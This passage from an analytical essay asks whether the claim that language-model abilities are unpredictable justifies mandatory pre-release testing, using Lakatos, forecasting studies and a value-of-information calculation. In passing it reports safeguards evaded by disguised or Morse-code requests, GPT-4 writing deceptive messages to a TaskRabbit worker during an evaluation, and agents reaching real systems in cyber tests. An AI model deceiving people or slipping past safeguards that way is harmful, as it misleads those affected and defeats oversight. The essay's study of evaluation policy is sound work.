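Here a version of the unpredictability claim does rule out some results, because it predicts that for some tasks the curve will bend away from the scaling law even when researchers measure success rates very precisely, without changing the metric. Hu and colleagues also prove that needing many correct steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the scaling law, because the hardest steps eventually slow progress on the whole task. So although Barak's point about long chains of reasoning explains why scores can rise steeply, it does not explain these cases.

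Hu and colleagues found accelerating curves on five of eight related BIG-Bench tasks. However, they measured all the models before fitting the curves, and they admit that they have not yet predicted performance on such tasks. Their definition is the best candidate for what Lakatos would call a progressive revision of the claim, because it has new content and some early support. They also warn that accelerated emergence could raise safety concerns. But they built on OpenAI's report and on the critique, and nothing suggests that they were following the evaluation programme's restated claims.

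Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University provides a closer connection. He co-wrote the 2022 survey with Wei, who thanks him in the reply for helpful discussions. A year after the reply, he and two colleagues published a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The method reduces the benchmark results of many existing models to three numbers per model, and uses those numbers to predict how stronger models will do on other tasks. They also registered predictions for future models, to check that the method had not merely fitted the current ones. So at least one person who had helped make the original claim went on to test whether abilities could be forecast. This does not show that Wei's reply gave him the idea, and the 2022 survey had already listed predicting future abilities among the reasons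 to study emergence.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) turned the original claim most directly into a research problem. It asks whether someone whose models all perform at chance on a task can predict whether the next generation will do better. Wei and colleagues had said that extrapolation fails in this situation. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when the ability would appear without any. The 2022 definition clearly shaped their question, but the question didn't require any of the revisions that defenders made in 2023.

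Critics of the claim also took up the problem. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say that a predictive model should identify "well in advance" the points at which accuracy begins to change. They cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the reasons for wanting predictable scores, along with the needs of engineers, economists and governments. The evaluation programme therefore had some influence on outside research, because companies that base decisions about a model on its capabilities can use forecasts. But that influence came from the practice of testing, and would have existed even if nobody had restated the claim.

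It doesn't matter much that most of these researchers worked outside the programme. Astronomers credited Le Verrier with Neptune even though Galle, who was not his assistant, found it, because Galle had searched where Le Verrier told him to. Defenders of the unpredictability claim gave outsiders much less guidance. They encouraged forecasting in general but did not say which forecasts would fail or by how much. Teams that test for dangerous capabilities may also have done forecasting research, and the argument would be stronger if that work began from the restated claims.

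It is also odd to credit the claim with this research, which is meant to make capabilities predictable. A successful positive heuristic normally produces evidence for a programme's assumptions, but here each accurate forecast makes the unpredictability claim less plausible. The argument makes more sense if the claim belongs to the protective belt and the programme's core is the need to test. Evaluators could then welcome good forecasts as earlier warning of what to test for, and drop the claim wherever forecasting works.

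## The case that the restatement was ad hoc

If evaluators can drop the unpredictability claim wherever forecasting works and go on testing as before, the claim may never have contributed much to their argument. A critic using Lakatos's terms would say that the metric critique removed most of the evidence for a premise, and that defenders replaced the premise with vaguer ones and kept the conclusion. No published author appears to have made the charge in those terms. The closest is a December 2023 letter in which six members of the US Congress complained about AI safety research in general. The rest of the case is a reconstruction from the wording of the replies, mainly Anderljung and colleagues' white paper.

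### A series of fallback positions

Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster wants to refute the claim that capabilities are unpredictable, using long addition as her example. She shows that token edit distance improves steadily as models grow. A defender of the claim answers that people want correct sums, so only exact match matters. She then derives the exact-match score from the error rate per token and gets it about right. The defender answers that she picked edit distance after seeing the results, and that nobody would have known to pick it beforehand. So she names her metric before the next model exists and forecasts its score to within a few points. Although she has now met both objections, the defender can still answer that a benchmark score is a poor guide to harm, and still hold that models will have dangerous abilities nobody can foresee.

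Anderljung and colleagues give the first two answers in one paragraph of their appendix, linked by "even if". The third comes from CSET and the international reports. Only the answer about choosing a metric implies anything about how well forecasters will do, so the other two, though they may be true, are ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense as replies to the metric critique.

Even the answer about choosing a metric was hard to refute as Anderljung and colleagues first wrote it. They say that the right choice is "often unknown a priori", and a forecaster could succeed on twenty tasks without contradicting "often". They don't say how small an error would count as success, or set a date by which they would give up the claim. They also doubt that the critique "comprehensively disproves" emergence, a standard that almost no paper about a limited set of tasks could meet. A refutable version might have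 named ten tasks and predicted that, until the end of 2025, forecasters who fixed their metric beforehand would miss the next model's exact-match score by more than ten points on at least five of them.

Without terms like these, no one has to settle the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a technical text from October 2026, still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly beyond some size, then reports that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that they appear suddenly.

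A better fallback was possible. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues, who still saw a tipping point under continuous metrics, redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher training loss lack and models with a lower loss have. This version ties the tipping point to a particular loss, so it would count against it if someone trained a new model past that loss and its scores on the same exams improved evenly throughout. It also gives up part of the 2022 claim, because developers can predict loss and, once they know the tipping point, roughly when a larger model will reach it. But Du and colleagues were studying how models learn, not defending rules about testing.

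The main reply to the fallback charge is that nobody retreated from one answer to the next. Anderljung and colleagues offered two reasons at once, and giving several reasons for a view doesn't necessarily mean preparing to abandon them one by one. They seem to have expected the situation to change, since they wrote that forecasts "presently" require a subjective choice of metric, and they called better prediction of capabilities a "crucial enabler" for well-targeted policy. Defenders also aren't the only ones who give the third answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) write that a model's loss is hard to translate into things society cares about, such as effects on jobs or harms.

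This reply clears the defenders of moving the goalposts, at least in 2023, but it doesn't supply the missing error margin. A white paper on regulation is perhaps an odd place to look for one, but this one used the claim as a premise for legal duties, and a regulator would need to know what evidence should count against it.

### The same proposal after the critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo posted their critique on 28 April 2023 and revised it on 22 May. The white paper followed in July, so no published version of it predates the critique. The closest substitute for an earlier version is the paper that Shevlane and colleagues published in May, most of which they presumably wrote without knowing of the critique. It shares some authors with the white paper and makes the same central recommendation, to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

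Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the dispute in the main text only with the words "Though debated" and a pointer to the appendix, then write that researchers have repeatedly observed the sudden improvements. The abstract and executive summary mention unexpected capabilities without this qualification. Near the end of the paper, Anderljung and colleagues list assumptions behind their proposal that would benefit from more scrutiny, including how dangerous models will become and whether training them will stay expensive. They leave out the assumption that specific abilities are hard to predict and treat it as settled there, writing that it is "very difficult to predict" which capabilities could emerge.

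The proposed minimum standards are risk assessments that include tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, fixed procedures for using the results to decide on release, and monitoring afterwards. These standards would have been the same even if the critique had been right about every curve. A critic can fairly say that the appendix's only effect on the proposal was to protect it from the critique.

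One reply is that the proposal had other support, including arguments about prompts, tools and further training. A footnote also contains better evidence of unpredictability than the curves in the main text. It quotes Steinhardt, who found that progress on machine-learning benchmarks was significantly faster than forecasters expected, and that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he did. It also reports that Gopher and a later DeepMind model, Chinchilla, beat forecasts on a broad multiple-choice exam, and that GPT-4 then beat them by a wide margin. These forecasts failed, and a change of metric does not explain why. But they concern how fast the whole field would move, not whether one developer can predict a larger model's abilities from its own smaller ones. Arguing from this evidence in the main text would have given the proposal a narrower premise that was easier to defend.

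Another reply is that the proposal could respond to a different kind of evidence. Its appendix on legal definitions discusses regulating only models more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Each more capable model found harmless would raise that threshold, so the rules would cover fewer models over time. The appendix also calls for clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, for instance those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The estimated cost of 10^26 operations is around $100 million or more in computation alone.

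The exemption for small developers depends on prediction. The justification for a computation threshold is that training computation goes along with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. A hostile reader will object that this treats abilities as foreseeable enough to exempt small developers but too unpredictable to exempt large ones. The two positions are compatible, for the reason Ganguli and colleagues gave in 2022. If overall capability rises smoothly with computation, a model far behind the leading models is unlikely to do something dangerous that none of them can do, but nobody has yet seen what a model ahead of them can do.

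The exemptions therefore answer the charge that nothing could ever reduce the amount of testing, but they depend on a cheap model or a clean test result. The authors do not say that a developer with a good forecasting record could test less, which is the change one would expect if the metric critique had affected the proposal. They also do not definitely recommend any one of the possible definitions.

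### Testing whether or not the danger is foreseen

The symmetry charge is that advocates treat opposite findings as support for the same policy. They take a dangerous ability that arrives as a surprise to show the need for testing, because nobody could have known about it otherwise, and they also treat an ability that forecasters see coming as a reason to test. Anderljung and colleagues make both kinds of argument. They argue for testing before release because improvements can be unpredictable, and they also advise developers to predict a new model's capabilities from small-scale experiments and, if necessary, take precautions such as more frequent evaluation during training.

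As a point about evidence, the charge is correct, and a little probability theory shows why. Suppose a dangerous ability has appeared in some model. Let T be the statement that mandatory testing is worthwhile, and S that the ability came as a surprise. Then

P(T) = P(T | S)·P(S) + P(T | not S)·P(not S).

Anyone who counts surprises as confirmation of T must also count successful forecasts as evidence against it. The probability of T before anyone knows whether an ability was a surprise is an average of its probabilities in the two cases, so those two probabilities cannot both be higher. Suppose an advocate starts at 70%, expects surprises half the time, and would move to 80% after one. She must then move to 60% if forecasters predicted the ability.

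The reply is that testing is something people do, and the same action can be sensible in two different situations. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. It is worth running when the probability of danger is above 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who predicts danger with 30% probability gives the developer a reason to test. So does having no usable forecast at all, if about one model in a hundred has turned out dangerous in the past. But a reliable forecast that puts the danger at 1 in 100,000 is a reason to skip the test. (All these numbers are invented.)

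So the symmetry charge leaves out the most informative case, in which forecasters correctly predict that a model will be harmless. A policy that required testing even then, whatever the forecasters' record, would be hard to defend as a response to unpredictability. The proposed exemption for models with no reasonable probability of danger covers part of this case. But in their advice about forecasting, Anderljung and colleagues discuss only how developers should respond to signs of danger, by running more evaluations or delaying training until they meet certain safety conditions. They do not say that a reassuring forecast could justify fewer evaluations.

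Foresight does change what advocates want developers to do, though. A developer who expects a dangerous ability can decide not to train the model, but that option is gone once the model is trained. The policy is therefore less symmetrical than the charge implies. Critics have a stronger case if they object only when advocates present each new surprise as proof that they were right.

### The letter from House Science Committee leaders

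On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee made a related complaint to the director of NIST, the US standards agency, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute and preparing to fund outside research. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, the six signatories included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They said that researchers in the field rely too much on one another's work, and that their findings lack "revision in response to critiques" from outside experts. They also saw significant disagreement about the field's scope and definitions.

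The signatories wanted evaluation done properly rather than rushed, and warned that new sets of tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) lists evaluation methods that lack validity and research that companies keep secret among their worries about funding. Two months later the research organisation Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to support the view that claims about AI and the methods of AI safety are contested and lack scientific validity. It wanted NIST to build agreement on sounder methods.

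The letter is weaker evidence about the metric critique than it may seem. CSET's explainer suggests that the work the signatories described as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" was the 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues. But the letter's footnote pairs the critique with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers described their early experiments with GPT-4. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran no experiments on GPT-4. They rescored older models to see whether performance changed suddenly with size, which can't show whether the Microsoft researchers were right about what GPT-4 could do. The signatories, or their staff, may have confused two meanings of "emergent", and if so, their mistake is an example of the problem with definitions that they raised.

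Their general complaint also differs from the ad hoc charge. They saw too little revision, whereas the charge is that defenders revised the claim without adding anything testable. Defenders had already answered expert criticism of the unpredictability claim before the letter, in Wei's post and the white paper's appendix, and Barak gave a more careful answer eight days after it. The complaint fits the recommendations better than it fits the claim, because the recommendations hardly changed.

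### The critics' own change of position

Defenders can answer that the critics were no more careful with the word "predictable". In 2023 the critics showed that some curves look smooth in hindsight, and Schaeffer then told Stanford's news service that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming. A caption in Quanta Magazine describes the trio as suggesting that emergent abilities are "both predictable and gradual". The magazine quotes Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who objected that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities were "still unpredictable". Li's objection is close to what Anderljung and colleagues say about surrogate metrics, and she was criticising the paper, not defending a testing policy.

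A year after the critique, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a team that included three of the critique's authors, asked why prediction had "remained elusive". They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely models' scores followed their training computation. On one set of science questions, they first scored each model by the log-probability it gave to the correct answer. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). When they scored models by the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, only about 40% did. Accuracy, the score that developers usually publish, followed computation even less closely. The team calls these benchmarks comparatively simple but "highly difficult to predict".

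The critics had thus given up much of what "predictable" suggested in 2023, as defenders had given up much of what "emergent" suggested in 2022. But the critics also traced the trouble to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers, and proposed that forecasters might predict those too. Other researchers can test whether this improves forecasts. By Lakatos's standard, that makes it a better revision than the white paper's appendix, which named a difficulty for forecasters but no result that would show it had been overcome.

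## Whether testing before release depends on unpredictability

On the third view of the episode, the charge of ad hoc rescue fails because nothing needed rescuing. The case for pre-deployment testing, on this view, holds without the claim that the metric critique attacked, and the white paper's recommendations survived the critique unchanged because they had never depended on the shape of the curves.

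The view is easiest to check with the argument for testing, again a reconstruction, written out in steps.

1. Some new frontier model may be able to do things that would enable severe harm.
2. Such abilities can appear suddenly as models get larger.
3. Nobody can reliably foresee from smaller models which new model will have them.
4. Tests on the finished model can show whether it has them.
5. If a test finds such an ability, someone will withhold the model, restrict it or add safeguards.
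6. The harm is hard to undo once the developer has released the model.
7. Testing costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

So someone should test every new frontier model before its release.

### What survives without sharpness and unpredictability

The argument for testing before release does not need the premise that abilities appear in sudden jumps, which is the part of the 2022 claim that the metric critique damaged most. That premise mattered only as a reason for thinking that nobody can foresee dangerous abilities, and an ability that develops gradually can also surprise a developer who was not measuring it.

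Unpredictability is harder to remove from the argument. If we drop the premise and leave open how well forecasting works, the argument still holds as long as developers are unsure of a model's abilities when they decide whether to release it. If we assume instead that forecasters can always predict those abilities, the conclusion fails, because developers would already know whether a model is dangerous and could decide whether to release it without a test.

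The argument for testing before release requires only uncertainty at the time of the decision, which is a weaker condition than unpredictability. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 15 percentage points, and testers think that danger begins at 50%. The ability is predictable by most ordinary standards, but the developer still does not know whether the model will reach 50%.

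*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a critique of current testing, supports this reading. It lists what must be true before a developer can infer from a passed test that an existing model is safe. The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm and drawn out everything the model can do. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the real tasks they represent. None of these assumptions concerns how abilities change with scale.

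Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separately list seven assumptions for forecasting what *future* models will do. Several of these concern scale, but they require abilities to be predictable. For instance, a milder "precursor" ability has to appear before the dangerous one, and the gap in training computation between the two has to be wide enough for evaluators to notice the precursor and stop. They give possible sharp jumps in ability as one reason to doubt that the gap is wide enough. A follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), observes that developers' arguments for safety often assume that evaluators will see precursors first. A strong version of the 2022 claim would undermine that assumption, so it supports testing finished models only by weakening the case for relying on early warnings.

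The premise that someone will act on test results matters more than the attention it gets in the debate suggests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises designers of safety tests to identify the decision the results will inform before they choose threat models or tasks. If a developer would release the model whatever the testers found, the test cannot prevent any harm, however surprising the model's abilities are. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, shows how easily action can lag behind results. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed its live system only three times. The study interprets this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though the pattern would have been the same if the firm had bundled many changes into a few updates. The firm was not testing for catastrophic abilities, for which the same delay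 would matter more.

### Using a claim without needing it

An argument depends on a claim *logically* if the conclusion no longer follows without it. It depends on the claim *rhetorically* if the people making the argument use the claim to persuade others, whether or not they need it. Barnett and Thiergart's paper is an example of rhetorical dependence. They introduce the subject by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said of predicting the next model's abilities that "it's like a fun guessing game for us." Their assumptions about testing existing models do not use the claim that capabilities are unpredictable.

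Shevlane and colleagues do much the same. They open with capabilities that are hard to forecast, but the four uses they give for test results would make sense even if capabilities were predictable: deciding whether to train a model, deciding how to release it, informing outsiders and choosing security measures. They also point out that regulators of food, drugs, airliners and cars rely on tools for assessing the risks of new products; the case for crash tests does not depend on the safety of cars changing unpredictably with their size.

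The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is a harder case because, besides unexpected capabilities, it names two problems for regulators that could each matter even if capabilities were predictable. One is that users find ways around safeguards, for example by disguising an instruction as harmless text. They can do this whether or not the developer foresaw the ability that the safeguard restricts. The other is that models spread. In 2023 Meta allowed researchers to apply for access to the weights (the trained parameters) of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. This is good evidence that a release can be hard to undo, even when the developer has correctly predicted what the model can do.

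But Anderljung and colleagues connect both problems to the first one. They say that safeguards need to cover dangers the developer does not know about, and that a dangerous ability may reach criminals before anyone has noticed it. They also derive the need for testing directly from unpredictability. The logic of their argument, as written, therefore depends at least partly on the claim, even though they could have argued for testing without it. The third view is more plausible as an account of the practice of testing than of this defence of it.

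The claim that nobody can foresee what models will do can still do harm when it is used rhetorically. A legislator who accepted mandatory testing because of it may have accepted more testing than the argument's other premises support. How much more depends on how much a test reveals that a forecast does not.

### What a test adds to a forecast

Decision theorists value information by how much it lowers the expected loss from a decision. The following calculation, with invented numbers, applies the idea to a release. A developer has a forecast of how capable a new model will be on some scale. The true value follows a normal distribution around the forecast, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the spread), and danger begins at a fixed threshold T. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

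p = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The loss from releasing a model above the threshold is H, which should include only the harm that the model adds to what people could do without it. Anderljung and colleagues make the same point about risk assessment. The loss from withholding a model below the threshold is B, the benefits that users miss. Releasing a safe model or withholding a dangerous one causes no loss.

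Without a test, the developer expects to lose pH by releasing the model and (1 − p)B by withholding it, and should choose the smaller loss. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model if it is safe and withhold it if it is dangerous, and so avoid that loss altogether. Therefore

value of a perfect test = min(pH, (1 − p)B) − cost of the test.

The table uses H = 100 and B = 10 and leaves out the cost of the test.

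| Forecast | Spread | Chance of danger | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from withholding | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the threshold | 20 | 16% | 15.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 points below the threshold | 10 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 points below the threshold | 5 | 0.003% | 0.003 | 10.0 | 0.003 |
| At the threshold | Any | 50% | 50 | 5 | 5 |

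When the forecast is two standard deviations below the threshold, the test is worth about 2.3. Halving the spread puts the forecast four standard deviations below, and the test's value falls to 0.003, so the forecast can replace the test for nearly all purposes. When the forecast is at the threshold, the test is worth 5 whatever the spread, and a more precise forecast helps only if it also moves the estimate away from the threshold.

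A test is worth most when the developer is indifferent between the two choices, which happens when pH = (1 − p)B. With these values of H and B, that is at p = 1/11, about 1.3 standard deviations below the threshold, where the test is worth 9.1.

The formula has no term for whether the ability grows smoothly or in jumps. If a forecaster's spread is 20 points, the test is worth 8.4 even when the curve is perfectly smooth, almost four times as much as with a spread of 10. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that some curves are smooth, but they did not measure how far off a forecast based on those curves would be. Their critique therefore gave developers no reason to test less, although a good record of actual forecasts could.

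### Rare failures of the forecast

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare, which matters most when the calculation favours skipping the test. If a test costs 0.1, it is worth running for models forecast to fall up to 3.1 standard deviations below the threshold. If the harm were a hundred times greater, that limit would rise only to 4.3. A regulator who trusted these figures could exempt a model forecast to fall well below the threshold, even if the possible harm was enormous.

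Real forecasts can fail in ways that the estimated spread does not cover. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the forecasting method breaks down for the next model, perhaps because the developer has changed how it trains models, and that if it does, the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. For the forecast four standard deviations below the threshold, the chance of danger rises from 0.003% to about 0.5%. The test is then worth 0.5, about 160 times as much as before.

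In this calculation, a sudden jump is a rare and very large forecast error. Advocates of testing therefore don't need to claim that abilities are generally unpredictable. Forecasts that fail badly once in a hundred times may be enough to justify testing a model that looks safe. This claim is much weaker than the one from 2022 and harder to refute. Even a method that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing twenty good forecasts in a row.

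Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no forecasting record yet, and that there might be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones to build a good record. Anderljung and colleagues point out in their appendix on legal definitions that a new model may use less computation than a model known to be safe and still be riskier, because its developer used a better algorithm or better data. So a forecaster who has followed one family of models may have learned little about the next.

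### When the test can be wrong too

The perfect test is an idealisation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. In its example, people discovered only after a system's release that it consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code.

If a test misses a share m of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm, it is worth (1 − m)pH when the developer would otherwise release the model. For the forecast two standard deviations below the threshold, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models is still useful, since it is worth 1.6, compared with 2.3 for a perfect test.

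At the threshold, the test has to be much better. A developer who releases the model after a pass has an expected loss of 50m, while one who withholds it without testing expects to lose 5. The test is therefore worth 5 − 50m, or nothing if it misses at least one dangerous model in ten. A test that unreliable adds nothing at the threshold, where a more precise forecast may not help either, and the developer should withhold the model even if it passes. In practice, developers also have intermediate choices. For models whose risk assessments are inconclusive, Anderljung and colleagues suggest tighter control over who can obtain the weights and close monitoring, for a period such as 12 months.

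Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled a different weakness of tests. They treat the result of a set of tests as a lower bound, namely the most dangerous thing that the testers saw the model do. In the simplest version, testers detect danger at a constant rate k per point on the scale. The chance that they notice a model which is d points past the threshold is then

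1 − exp(−kd).

With k = 0.1, testers have a 39% chance of noticing a model that is 5 points past the threshold, 63% at 10 points and 95% at 30. They also underestimate how dangerous the model is by 10 points on average (1/k).

This is a problem for anyone who justifies testing by sudden jumps. By this formula, a test on a finished model is quite likely to detect an ability that has jumped far past the threshold. The test is more likely to miss an ability that has gradually risen just above it, although the harm may then be smaller too. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests for more severe dangers and tests near the current frontier. Forecasts would help, since testers could use them to judge which threshold the next model is approaching.

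Testers also need forecasts to cover the time between tests. Evaluators cannot run tests constantly, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, and a model can improve in the meantime. A developer therefore has to stop some distance short of the threshold, and choosing that distance requires predicting how much the model could improve before the next test.

### Reasons to test after a perfect forecast

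If a developer's forecasts are never wrong, the calculation above implies that testing what the model can do is worth nothing to that developer. Someone may still have other reasons to test.

One reason is that forecasts depend on test results. Anderljung and colleagues hope for scaling laws that would predict dangerous abilities from a model's training data, algorithm and computation. Researchers must test many models for those abilities to fit such a law, and must test the next model to check whether the law still holds. This does not quite establish that every model needs a test before release, because small models and a sample of released ones could supply the data. But a developer who stopped testing altogether would eventually have no reason to keep trusting its forecasts.

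Outsiders have a stronger reason to want testing before release, because they cannot see how much a developer knows. Suppose a developer and a regulator both expect a model to fall 20 points below the threshold, but the developer's forecast has a spread of 5 points and the regulator's has a spread of 20. The same test is worth 0.003 to the developer and 8.4 to the regulator. The developer could announce its forecast, but a company that wants to release its product has a motive to sound confident.

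Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes, which charge a company for the harm it imposes on others, do not produce the best outcome in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They favour a policy in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether the developer may release the system publicly or must withdraw it. Because this policy allows immediate release, their result supports giving a regulator the power to require tests but does not support testing every system.

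A developer may also have to convince a skeptical reviewer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. For current AI systems, Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument", which uses test results to show that the model cannot cause catastrophic harm even if it tries. Even an accurate private forecast would not meet this standard.

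Their sketch also includes a forecast. It leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and added software, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original training computation. Once a model has used up the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. The sketch's target is less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Neither a test nor a forecast could come close to demonstrating that directly, so reviewers would have to judge how the different kinds of evidence fit together.

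*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of information that a company could give outside evaluators, from a rough description of the training data to the design of the software that lets a model act as an agent. More detail allows more accurate evaluations but exposes more of the company's secrets. A company might prefer to share only the small-model results behind its forecast, but outsiders who check those results by rerunning the tests are still testing models.

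The safeguards need tests as well. If a perfect forecaster predicts that a model *can* help to make a weapon, the developer may still want to release it for other purposes, with safeguards that stop this use. Anderljung and colleagues ask for a rigorous assessment of how reliable such safeguards are. The earlier formula applies here, using the probability that the safeguards fail. If the model is certainly dangerous without its safeguards and they have a 5% chance of failing, releasing it has an expected loss of 5 and withholding it has an expected loss of about 9.5, so a perfect test of the safeguards is worth 5. This is a good reason for testing before release, but not for the dangerous-capability evaluations at issue in 2023, which measure what a model can do but not necessarily what the safeguards prevent.

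A perfect forecast would weaken the security reason for testing before release. Shevlane and colleagues want test results to help decide how strictly a developer protects a model. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and one with dangerous abilities needs protection from the moment it has them. A good forecast made before training would therefore be a better guide to how much protection the model needs than a test made afterwards.

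### What testing costs

Testing every model is expensive. Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, repeated five times, requires a million queries per model. Running just one task in some tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a statistical method that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs while changing the scores by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

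Those settings used writing tasks and questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The savings may be smaller for dangerous abilities, where one success in several hundred attempts can matter, because Pilditch's method is designed to test for longer when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. He suggests spending the saved effort on the boundaries of what models can do, where uncertainty is greatest. This agrees with the calculation above, in which tests are most valuable fairly close to the threshold.

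Testing also delays the benefits of a safe model. If withholding a safe model for a year loses benefits worth 10, a month-long test loses about 0.8. When the forecast is two standard deviations below the threshold, a perfect test would then be worth about 1.5 instead of 2.3, before subtracting the cost of staff and computing.

Tests can also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that others could train models on the questions used in dangerous-capability evaluations, and that published results might lead competitors to rush their own releases. Running a test may also do damage. When the Alignment Research Center evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues thought that, in the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can spread by itself might let it do so. In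 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached real organisations' computer systems during cyber evaluations.

A 1-in-50 chance of causing damage worth 20 lowers a test's expected net benefit by another 0.4, leaving about 1.1 of the original 2.3. This risk probably grows with the model's abilities, so the models that most need testing may also be the most dangerous to test. Forecasting from weaker models largely avoids this problem, so advocates of testing also have a safety reason to want abilities to be predictable.

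### What independence means for the restated claims

If the case for testing does not depend on the claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable, then defenders who restated the claim were not rescuing testing. The restatement could still be an ad hoc revision of a theory about AI models, but a critic could not explain it as a way of keeping the tests.

Advocates who tell critics that testing never needed the claim of unpredictability cannot then cite the next surprising model as a reason for more tests. If evidence of unpredictability does strengthen the case for testing, the metric critique weakened that case to the extent that it undermined the evidence.

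The calculation suggests that the case for testing is only partly independent of unpredictability. Even with good forecasts, some testing is worthwhile near a danger threshold or where outsiders must check a developer's claims. But a rule that covers every new frontier model, including those forecast to be far below any danger, is justified only if forecast errors are wide or occasionally very large, or if the need for outside checks is reason enough. The restated claim therefore matters for a rule this broad, such as one built on Anderljung and colleagues' precaution of treating every leading next-generation model as possibly dangerous. The claim's defenders would have to say how large they expect the errors to be and how often they expect forecasts to fail badly.

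## Whether abilities can be forecast from smaller models

Since 2023, several research groups have tried to predict larger models' scores. Their results provide a rough check on the two numbers in the restated claims, Wei's factor of two and Barak's factor of ten. A forecast is better evidence if it reaches far ahead, has a small error, and was made before anyone had tested the larger model. Most published forecasts fail the last condition because they are backtests on existing models.

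The usual measure of a forecast's reach is training computation, C ≈ 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, doubling the model's size quadruples the computation. Wei's factor of two in computation then corresponds to a model only 1.4 times as large, and Barak's factor of ten corresponds to a model about 3.2 times as large.

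### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often a 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed. Their method, PassUntil, has a model retry a question until an answer passes. Because they scaled the training text with model size, the target model took about 2.6 times as much computation to train as the largest model used for the forecast.

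They fitted the curve in two ways. One used the average success rate over the whole test, and the other fitted each question separately, also using the model's loss on the hardest questions. The figures in brackets are errors relative to the actual rate.

| Task and training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% (+9%) | 5.99% (−0.05%) |
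| Writing code, trained on the mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% (+21%) | 4.40% (+3%) |
| Understanding dates, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% (+9%) | 0.35% (+2%) |
| Naming films from emoji, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% (−9%) | 0.31% (+19%) |

The abstract reports the 0.05% error, the best of the eight, and states that this forecast was made before the larger model was trained. The researchers published the forecast together with the result, so readers have to trust them that the forecast came first. Fitting each question separately gave a better forecast in three rows and a worse one in the fourth, and the smaller models' scores did not obviously show which row would be the exception.

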